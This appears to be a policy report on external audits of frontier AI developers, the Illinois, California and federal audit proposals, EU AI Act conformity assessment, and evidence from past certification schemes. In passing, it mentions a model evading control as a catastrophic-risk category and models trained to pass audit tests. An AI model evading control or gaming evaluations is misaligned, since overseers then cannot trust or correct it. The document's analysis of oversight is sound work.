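AAL-2 was expected to become achievable by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways of protecting trade secrets. The two highest levels need technology that isn't ready. An AAL-3 auditor would want cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and software that detects unannounced changes. AAL-4 also requires a way to verify that the chips report accurately. AAL-3 is estimated to be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments begin soon.

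For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The minimum is modest because an AAL-1 audit provides little information about a company beyond the one system examined. It would still be an improvement for companies that no outsider assesses.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 committed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to outside audits without giving any dates. On 3 December, after the companies met the government's AI task force, the White House published a timetable, which Stan sets out:

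| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping its commitments |

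The accord covers companies that have avoided other commitments, such as Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice. But the commitments are voluntary, and the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The timetable also doesn't specify the audit criteria, what qualifications the auditor needs, what access it will get, or whether anyone will publish the audit report. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring either a firm that reads policies without testing any models or a team of specialists to do an AAL-2 audit.

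The order of the dates makes this worse, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before its own minimum standards, which are the criteria for the audit, are due. The auditor must either help write those standards and later judge its own work, or agree a price and a schedule without knowing what it will be checking. The board committee's January meeting will also probably come before there are any substantial audit findings to discuss, since even an AAL-1 audit takes weeks.

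### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that qualifies later gets 90 days to comply. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date gives auditors roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

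The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. Those rules require the company to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and release a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. This definition excludes emotional dependence on chatbots, which Brundage and colleagues would include.

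The report must also assess the company's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. This is a clear advantage over the accord, whose published timetable includes no commitments to the public.

The main weakness is that the company writes its own framework. The Act requires it to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't set them, and the auditor checks compliance. A company with lax thresholds could therefore follow them and receive a good report.

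The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A company that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first fine is at most 0.2 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue and close to the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit. A company that cared only about money might skip the first audit and risk the fine, but bad publicity would probably deter companies more than the fine would.

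### California's two laws and Virginia's study

California's SB 813 creates rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire them. The State Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the governor approved it ten days later (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending them.

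An applicant must demonstrate its competence and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. According to the bill's history on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site, an earlier version would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. The enacted version directs the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups, but does not require it to write a common test. Two state-recognised organisations could therefore assess the same model by different methods and reach opposite conclusions.

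Developers also have little legal reason to use these organisations, because a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Demand will probably have to come from customers, investors and insurers.

The companion law requires California to open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it would probably not include a purely voluntary audit under the White House accord.

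Registering is much easier than obtaining a licence. Auditors describe their services and list the standards they use and any accreditations they have. The register must state that California doesn't endorse them. The rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company within the past 12 months. They must also report any gaps in the evidence or access they had, which should help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

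AB 1405 has weaker limits on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after their part ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

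Virginia considered licensing verification organisations but decided to study the idea instead. Under the original bill, described in VPAP's *SB384* (2026), a state technology agency would have issued the licences. The final law, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), directs the commission to evaluate whether a framework is feasible, what it would cost and whether usable measures of risk exist, and to report by 1 November 2026. The law doesn't create any verification organisation or require an audit, though Fathom (2026), which promotes such organisations, called it "landmark" legislation.

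### The federal proposal to license auditors

A national law could go further than any of these. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a verification organisation. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre that tests AI models, would license and oversee these organisations.

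The draft also addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit. According to the lawmakers' summary, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes, the verifier would have to ensure that the company's framework was adequate, as well as check that the company followed it. The verifier would then report to CAISI. This audit would be more useful but harder to carry out, because there is no agreed measure of an adequate framework.

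IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that audits would take place twice a year and that the draft would protect verifiers from liability. This protection could persuade cautious firms to enter a risky new business, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful. Brundage and colleagues prefer to protect only auditors who follow established best practices.

Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It includes independent audits and would set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress passes an audit requirement at least as strict as Illinois's,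 the state's law allows it to accept compliance with the federal rules instead.

### Access and confidentiality

An auditor needs to see information that a company has good reasons to keep secret. A leaked copy of a model's weights could let criminals run the model without safeguards, and details of a training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor. Auditors could also leak this information, especially if they work for several competing companies.

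Before a merger, companies often show sensitive records to a small "clean team" that takes no part in business decisions. AI auditors could similarly protect confidential information by working on the company's premises, using monitored laptops or dividing the material so that no one person sees everything. A sealed computing environment can prevent the auditors from copying the model and the company from seeing the tests and training the model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

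The Illinois law gives auditors access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents, but the company may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions make sense for model weights, but they could make it hard for auditors to document evidence from ordinary records. The law doesn't mention running tests on the model or interviewing staff, and it has no procedure for settling disputes about what is "reasonably necessary".

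Brundage and colleagues suggest adopting a rule from financial auditing. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion and report it. Otherwise, a company could get a better report by hiding a problem than by disclosing it.

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, which can be delicate, as a dispute at OpenAI illustrates. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

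The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

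The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to control what its employees share, even with a trusted evaluator. But if employees don't know what they may tell an auditor, the cautious ones will say very little. The audit contract could solve much of this problem by stating which employees the auditors may contact and which subjects those employees may discuss without a manager's approval.

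The Illinois law protects safety staff who tell the state, federal authorities or certain people within the company about serious dangers. It doesn't include the outside auditor among those recipients, so an employee who took the same concern to the auditor might have to rely on other laws for protection.

### Independence and payment

Under the Illinois and California laws, a company may pay its auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The company can still switch to a more lenient auditor, as it can with a certifier.

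That threat is unusually serious in this market because there are so few clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord. An audit firm whose only clients were four of them, each paying the same amount, would lose a quarter of its income if one left over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few big clients.

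A non-profit evaluator that takes no fee has a similar problem, since it needs the company's permission to examine the next model. Losing that access is in some ways worse than losing a fee, because the evaluator can't replace it by finding another customer.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay, but they don't settle who. One option is a levy on all frontier developers, with an outside body choosing each company's auditor.

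### Who would oversee the auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue that private firms should do most of the auditing because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. They also think it would be risky to give one institution so much power over AI. But they accept that private auditors need public supervision and propose an "auditor of auditors".

A proposed model for overseeing AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that inspects the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. An equivalent for AI would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also repeat part of an audit to see if it reached the same conclusion, which is a direct way to check whether auditors are working carefully.

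Established audit organisations stand to benefit from accreditation rules, which can keep out cheaper competitors as well as incompetent firms. The organisations that help to write the first standards will also find them easiest to meet. The proposal is still sensible, provided that people who don't sell audits have the final say on the standards.

California will have some of these powers once its two laws take full effect. It will be able to suspend a verification organisation or remove an auditor from the register, although neither law requires officials to inspect audits routinely. CAISI would have broader powers under the federal draft. The auditors that the six companies hire this December will start work before any of these arrangements exist.

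## Mandatory conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the law's requirements before it goes on sale or into use. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's full text with the July 2026 amendments marked. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

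### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A CV-screening tool falls under employment.

A provider may conclude that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs to a common format might qualify, but one that evaluates applicants from their CVs can't, because the exemption never covers profiling, which means evaluating people by automatically processing their personal data. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see the reasons later, but nobody has to approve them, so providers assess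 for themselves whether the main duties apply to them.

The Commission was due to publish guidelines on this classification by 2 February 2026. It missed the deadline, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026). In June, Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) described a published draft.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. The 2026 amendments narrowed the term "safety component". Software that plans a lift's stops to save passengers time would normally not count, but software that keeps the doors from closing on people would.

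### What the provider has to show

The requirements for the system itself are in Articles 9 to 15. For the CV tool, they might work like this:

| Article | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Run a risk management system | The company finds and reduces wrongful rejections of returning carers |
| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | The training data include enough people with gaps in their work history |
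| 11 | Keep technical documentation | A file records the tool's design, tests and known limits |
| 12 | Log events automatically | An investigator can trace how the tool ranked an applicant |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | The manual describes situations in which the tool performs badly |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | A recruiter can understand a ranking and overrule it |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The company states the tool's accuracy and how it measured it |

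These articles set goals without numerical thresholds. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define it. More concretely, it also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds performance for specific groups "when appropriate", so an employer might learn the error rate for returning carers before buying the tool, though the provider has some room to decide that including this figure isn't appropriate.

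Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data management, system changes, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. A small company can scale these procedures to its size and simplify some of them.

The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. An applicant who challenges a rejection a year later may therefore find that the record of her ranking no longer exists, even though the provider still has the technical documentation.

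### Self-assessment by the provider

The Act prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all except biometrics. The provider checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, checks the technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No notified body takes part. This procedure applies to software that marks exams, scores borrowers, ranks job applicants or helps border officials assess asylum claims.

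Suppose the company relies on its test of 400 returning carers, which found an error rate of 7 percent but couldn't rule out a true rate of 9 percent. If its staff misread that result as proof that the tool meets the 8 percent ceiling, they can complete the assessment and start selling the tool. The mistake could go unnoticed outside the company unless an authority later asks for the file.

The Commission can move these seven areas to assessment by a notified body without a new law. Article 43 requires it to consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, since requiring outside assessment would only create a queue if there were too few assessors.

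### Assessment by a notified body

Biometric systems, which include remote identification, sorting people into categories by their physical features, and emotion recognition, face stricter rules. A provider may choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission writes when standards are missing. If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must have a notified body assess the system.

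The only harmonised standard for the Act so far covers quality management, so a biometrics provider subject to these rules today would need an outside body to assess its system. This would probably also apply to the provider of an emotion recognition system like the one Autischer and colleagues assessed themselves.

A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Under Annex VII, it can obtain the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not necessarily get this much access.

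A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. The body can suspend, restrict or withdraw it, and must tell other notified bodies about certificates it has refused or withdrawn. This makes it harder for a rejected provider to apply to another body without that body knowing about the refusal, although the provider may still choose its assessor.

Providers cannot choose their notified body in two cases. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment, and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which the provider pays.

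National authorities designate notified bodies for particular kinds of AI. The European Union's amending regulation introduced codes for this purpose: 11 for product laws, three for biometrics and eight for the underlying technology, one of which includes AI agents. A body with expertise in medical scanners does not automatically qualify to assess face recognition. The Commission publishes a list of designated bodies and what each may assess, which providers should check early. The regulation cites delays in setting up national assessment frameworks as a reason for postponing the duties.

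### AI inside medical devices and other regulated products

If a hospital's medication tool counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment under the EU's device law, its provider follows the medical-device procedure. The assessors add the AI Act's requirements, including those on quality management, to their usual checks. The provider prepares one set of technical documentation for both laws. If a product also falls within Annex III of the AI Act, the procedure under the product law takes priority.

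Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying all the relevant harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, an AI safety component does not by itself remove that option, but the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Manufacturers mostly cannot use the option in practice until those documents are finished.

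Manufacturers may also struggle to find assessors. Bodies that already work under the product laws can temporarily assess compliance with the AI requirements too, if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's explanatory text, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the product duties begin. It helps manufacturers that prepare early, but those that wait will depend on how many bodies have been designated under the AI Act by August 2028.

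The amendments exempt most machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit individual AI Act requirements where the product law already protects people at least as well.

### From the declaration to a new assessment

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for the system's compliance. It then adds the CE marking, which is also used on toys and appliances sold in the EU. Software can carry a digital version that users access through the interface. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The CV tool's marking would have no such number, so a buyer could tell that the provider did the assessment itself.

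The provider also registers itself and the system in an EU database. Systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control go in a part of the database that is closed to the public. Critical infrastructure systems go in national registers instead. Public authorities have to register their use of most high-risk systems, but private employers don't. A job applicant could therefore find the CV tool in the database but not the companies that use it.

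After release, the provider follows a monitoring plan and reports serious incidents. These include deaths, injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider might have to report unlawful discrimination against returning carers. If the tool no longer meets the requirements, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties apply.

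A change is a substantial modification, and so requires a new assessment, only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For example, if the hiring company extends its tool from CVs to video interviews, it changes the intended purpose and needs a new assessment.

A customer can also take over the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This exception is fair to a company that never wanted such customers, but it also lets the company avoid these obligations by adding a sentence to its terms.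 The employer then has to assess a model it can't examine.

### What the first harmonised standard covers

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. An authority then assumes that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers, unless the authority can show otherwise. A provider that does not follow the standard can still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate this by its own means.

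EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard, is the first to become applicable as a harmonised standard under the AI Act. It did so on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* connects the standard mainly with Article 17, although it also says the standard "changes everything". Annex ZA, the part of a harmonised standard that matches its clauses to the law, reportedly links EN 18286 only to Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. A company that fully complies with EN 18286 would therefore gain no presumption that its training data are representative or that its CV tool is accurate.

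Sellers of the standard have been less careful. In July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The claim was three months too early and suggested a much wider effect than the standard has.

It is even unclear whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17 itself. Article 40 creates the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 in its request for standards. In 2026 the legislators added a paragraph that refers to a presumption for both sections, so they evidently expect one, but they did not change the sentence in Article 40 that creates it. Authorities will probably accept EN 18286 as good evidence of compliance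 either way, but a provider in a dispute might still have to argue in court that the presumption applies.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act because it is an international standard, not a European one made for the Act at the Commission's request, and the Official Journal has not published its reference for this purpose. It also lets a company choose its own scope and controls, whereas Article 17 prescribes what the quality management system must contain and requires it to ensure compliance with the Act.

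The AI Act recognises some voluntary certificates. A system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference and the certificate covers those requirements.

### Why the duties start late

Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Union said it delayed them mainly because standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities. Without standards, every provider would have had to work out alone what "appropriate" accuracy means, at considerable cost and with different results.

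The Commission's plan covers ten areas, including data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to a copy of its standards page on Longterm Wiki. Only quality management has a harmonised standard, and the remaining standards are unfinished. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is due for publication on 30 March 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. At the same pace, providers would have the risk management standard in early July 2027, five months before the first duties apply. That is very little time to redesign a product, and another failed enquiry could take up all of it.

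If the standards don't arrive, the Commission can write common specifications, which create the same presumption of conformity. It can also do so if a standard doesn't adequately address fundamental rights, as long as the Official Journal has published no reference to a standard for those requirements and none is likely soon.

The new dates also affect which systems are covered, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling more units of the same model. If the hiring company releases its tool in November 2027, it can sell that version indefinitely without a conformity assessment. If it later finds that the tool treats returning carers badly, a thorough redesign could make all the duties apply, so the company has a reason not to fix the fault. Most software changes too often for the exemption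 to last, however, and discrimination law applies throughout. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

### Enforcement and fines

Because the Act relies so much on self-assessment, it depends heavily on enforcement after a product is on sale. National market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's documentation and act against systems that break the rules. A body that enforces equality law can also request the documents through the surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if necessary. For the CV tool, this may be the most useful power, because it could let people who know discrimination law see the test results for returning carers.

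According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people can complain to a surveillance authority and obtain explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. To use either right, an applicant first has to suspect that a tool played a part in her rejection.

The maximum fines depend on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI in a way the Act prohibits | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
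| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small ones. If the hiring company is small, with a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined at most €600,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, while a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The amendments extended the lower ceiling for the second and third kinds of breach to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business.

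The AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect business premises, order a company to explain its system, and fine the company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it instead of a national authority. Putting one specialised regulator in charge makes sense, since few national authorities could examine such a model.

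These powers are considerable, but a provider that expects no inspection has little reason to fear even a large fine. Early in 2026, Digital Watch reported that several member states had not yet designated their enforcement bodies. In most Annex III categories, no notified body will have checked the system beforehand.

### Private standards bodies and questions of rights

Committees of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, turn the Act's broad terms into detailed requirements. This work involves political and legal questions, such as how often a hiring tool may wrongly reject women, but voters can't remove the committee members, and wealthy companies can send more experts than a charity can. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission for more openness about this work.

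Defenders can point to limits on the committees' power. The Commission requests the standards and assesses them before the Official Journal publishes their references. Article 40 requires participants to ensure a balanced representation of interests. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that consumer experts were involved in EN 18286 from the start through ANEC, a European consumer organisation. Providers can also comply by other means, and no standard can override discrimination law or prevent a court from applying it.

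This answers the formal question of who makes the law well, but it is less convincing in practice. A small company will rarely pay lawyers to defend its own method when it can follow a standard and gain the presumption of conformity, and a biometrics company that departs from the standards loses the option of self-assessment. The committees' standards will therefore shape most products.

The committees can also affect rights by leaving a question open. For example, prEN 18228 does not set an acceptable level of risk. Keeping such choices away from standards bodies protects applicants only if a public authority makes those choices instead. The Commission could do that for hiring tools through guidelines or, where standards are missing, common specifications, but so far the seller chooses the 8 percent figure.

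## Evidence on whether certification changes behaviour

A buyer can't see how carefully a company works. A certificate helps only if it is harder for careless companies to get than for careful ones. Economists call such a certificate a signal.

Suppose 80 percent of the companies that sell hiring tools are careful. All of the companies apply for a certificate, and 95 percent of the careful ones pass. If 60 percent of the careless ones pass too, then out of every 100 companies, 76 careful and 12 careless ones get the certificate. The chance that a certified company is careful is:

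76 / (76 + 12) = 86 percent

That is barely better than the 80 percent the buyer started with. If only 10 percent of the careless companies pass, the result is:

76 / (76 + 2) = 97 percent

The careful companies did equally well in both cases, so the certificate's value depended on how many careless ones the auditor turned away.

A certificate's usefulness also depends on which companies apply. Suppose half of the careful companies don't apply, because their reputation already wins them customers, while every careless company does. With the lenient auditor, 38 careful and 12 careless companies are certified, so only 76 percent of certificate holders are careful. A buyer would do better picking a company at random. This is adverse selection, in which the worst companies are the keenest to join. A strict auditor could still make the certificate useful by certifying the same 38 careful companies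 but only 2 careless ones, so that 95 percent of certificate holders were careful.

A certificate could identify the better companies perfectly without improving any of them. If certified companies behave better than others, it may be because better companies joined (selection) or because joining made them better (an effect). A buyer choosing a supplier can benefit in either case, but a government that wants to reduce harm needs certification to change how companies behave.

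### Privacy seals on websites

Adverse selection has happened in practice. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) used automated tests to check about half a million popular websites for problems such as spam and spyware. TRUSTe, the company that issued the best-known privacy seal, relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Of the 924 sites with its seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without it.

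SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised, ran the tests, which covered behaviour that TRUSTe's rules mostly didn't restrict. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. But users probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, so the comparison is a fair test of what they expected from certified sites, though it isn't entirely fair to TRUSTe.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by calling its certification process rigorous. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every successful site had to change something before being certified. The failure rate proves little, because 12 percent of applicants also fail in the first calculation above, and the certificate there is still weak. The required changes would be better evidence of an effect if TRUSTe had shown that they mattered to users.

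TRUSTe rarely penalised the sites it certified. Edelman cites a company fact sheet that listed two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change its practices. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year, so it would have lost a fee each time it refused or revoked a certificate.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. At the general rate, about seven would have been, so the difference could be chance. BBBOnLine later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. A strict certifier can struggle to stay in business when a lenient one sells a similar-looking seal.

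Edelman suggests that some buyers are slow to learn to ignore a worthless seal. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later members could benefit from the trust those companies had earned. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy by the later tests, compared with 3.4 percent of those on the January 2006 list. ISO/IEC 42001 is at a similar early stage, with well-known companies among its first certificate holders.

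### Pollution from chemical plants

The American chemical industry created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices and report on their own progress. When King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

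King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and adjusted for each facility's size and type of product. The companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, polluted more than others in their sector. As members, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly.

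Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures of this kind. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but this figure doesn't show whether non-members did better or worse.

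Even careful comparisons are difficult because the companies that join may differ from those that don't. Companies with old equipment, for example, may be keen to join and slow to improve, whatever the programme does. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) therefore looked for circumstances that pushed a company to join without directly affecting the plant under study. Local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but wouldn't by itself clean up its plant in Louisiana. In the final analysis of 3,278 plants, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. An earlier draft had found smaller increases, and only in some models, so the exact figure is doubtful. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

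Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. The studies may have missed a small benefit, but they do not support the idea that adding an auditor is enough to change behaviour.

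One likely reason is that the practices prescribed activities and left the results to each company. A member had to reduce its waste, but King and Lenox note that it could do so by using less paper in its offices. A certifier can confirm that such a programme exists without finding any change in emissions. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, because it also lets the company set its own limits.

Research on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, is somewhat more encouraging. In 2005, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 US facilities and found that those with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than the others, after allowing for past performance and the decision to certify. These facilities were already subject to the Clean Air Act, so the certificate supplemented government supervision. Philippe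 Barla's smaller 2007 study of Quebec's pulp and paper mills found little consistent improvement after certification. ISO 14001 has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 42001, so an AI certificate might also help in some settings and do nothing in others.

### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who filed false reports could lose their licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements.

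Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
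3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers re-measure some plants under the old system, when the auditors didn't expect it. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. A suspiciously high share of the auditors' figures, about 73 percent, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' figures.

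Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest at the plants with the new terms, so the improvement came from their incentives and did not require more honest auditors.

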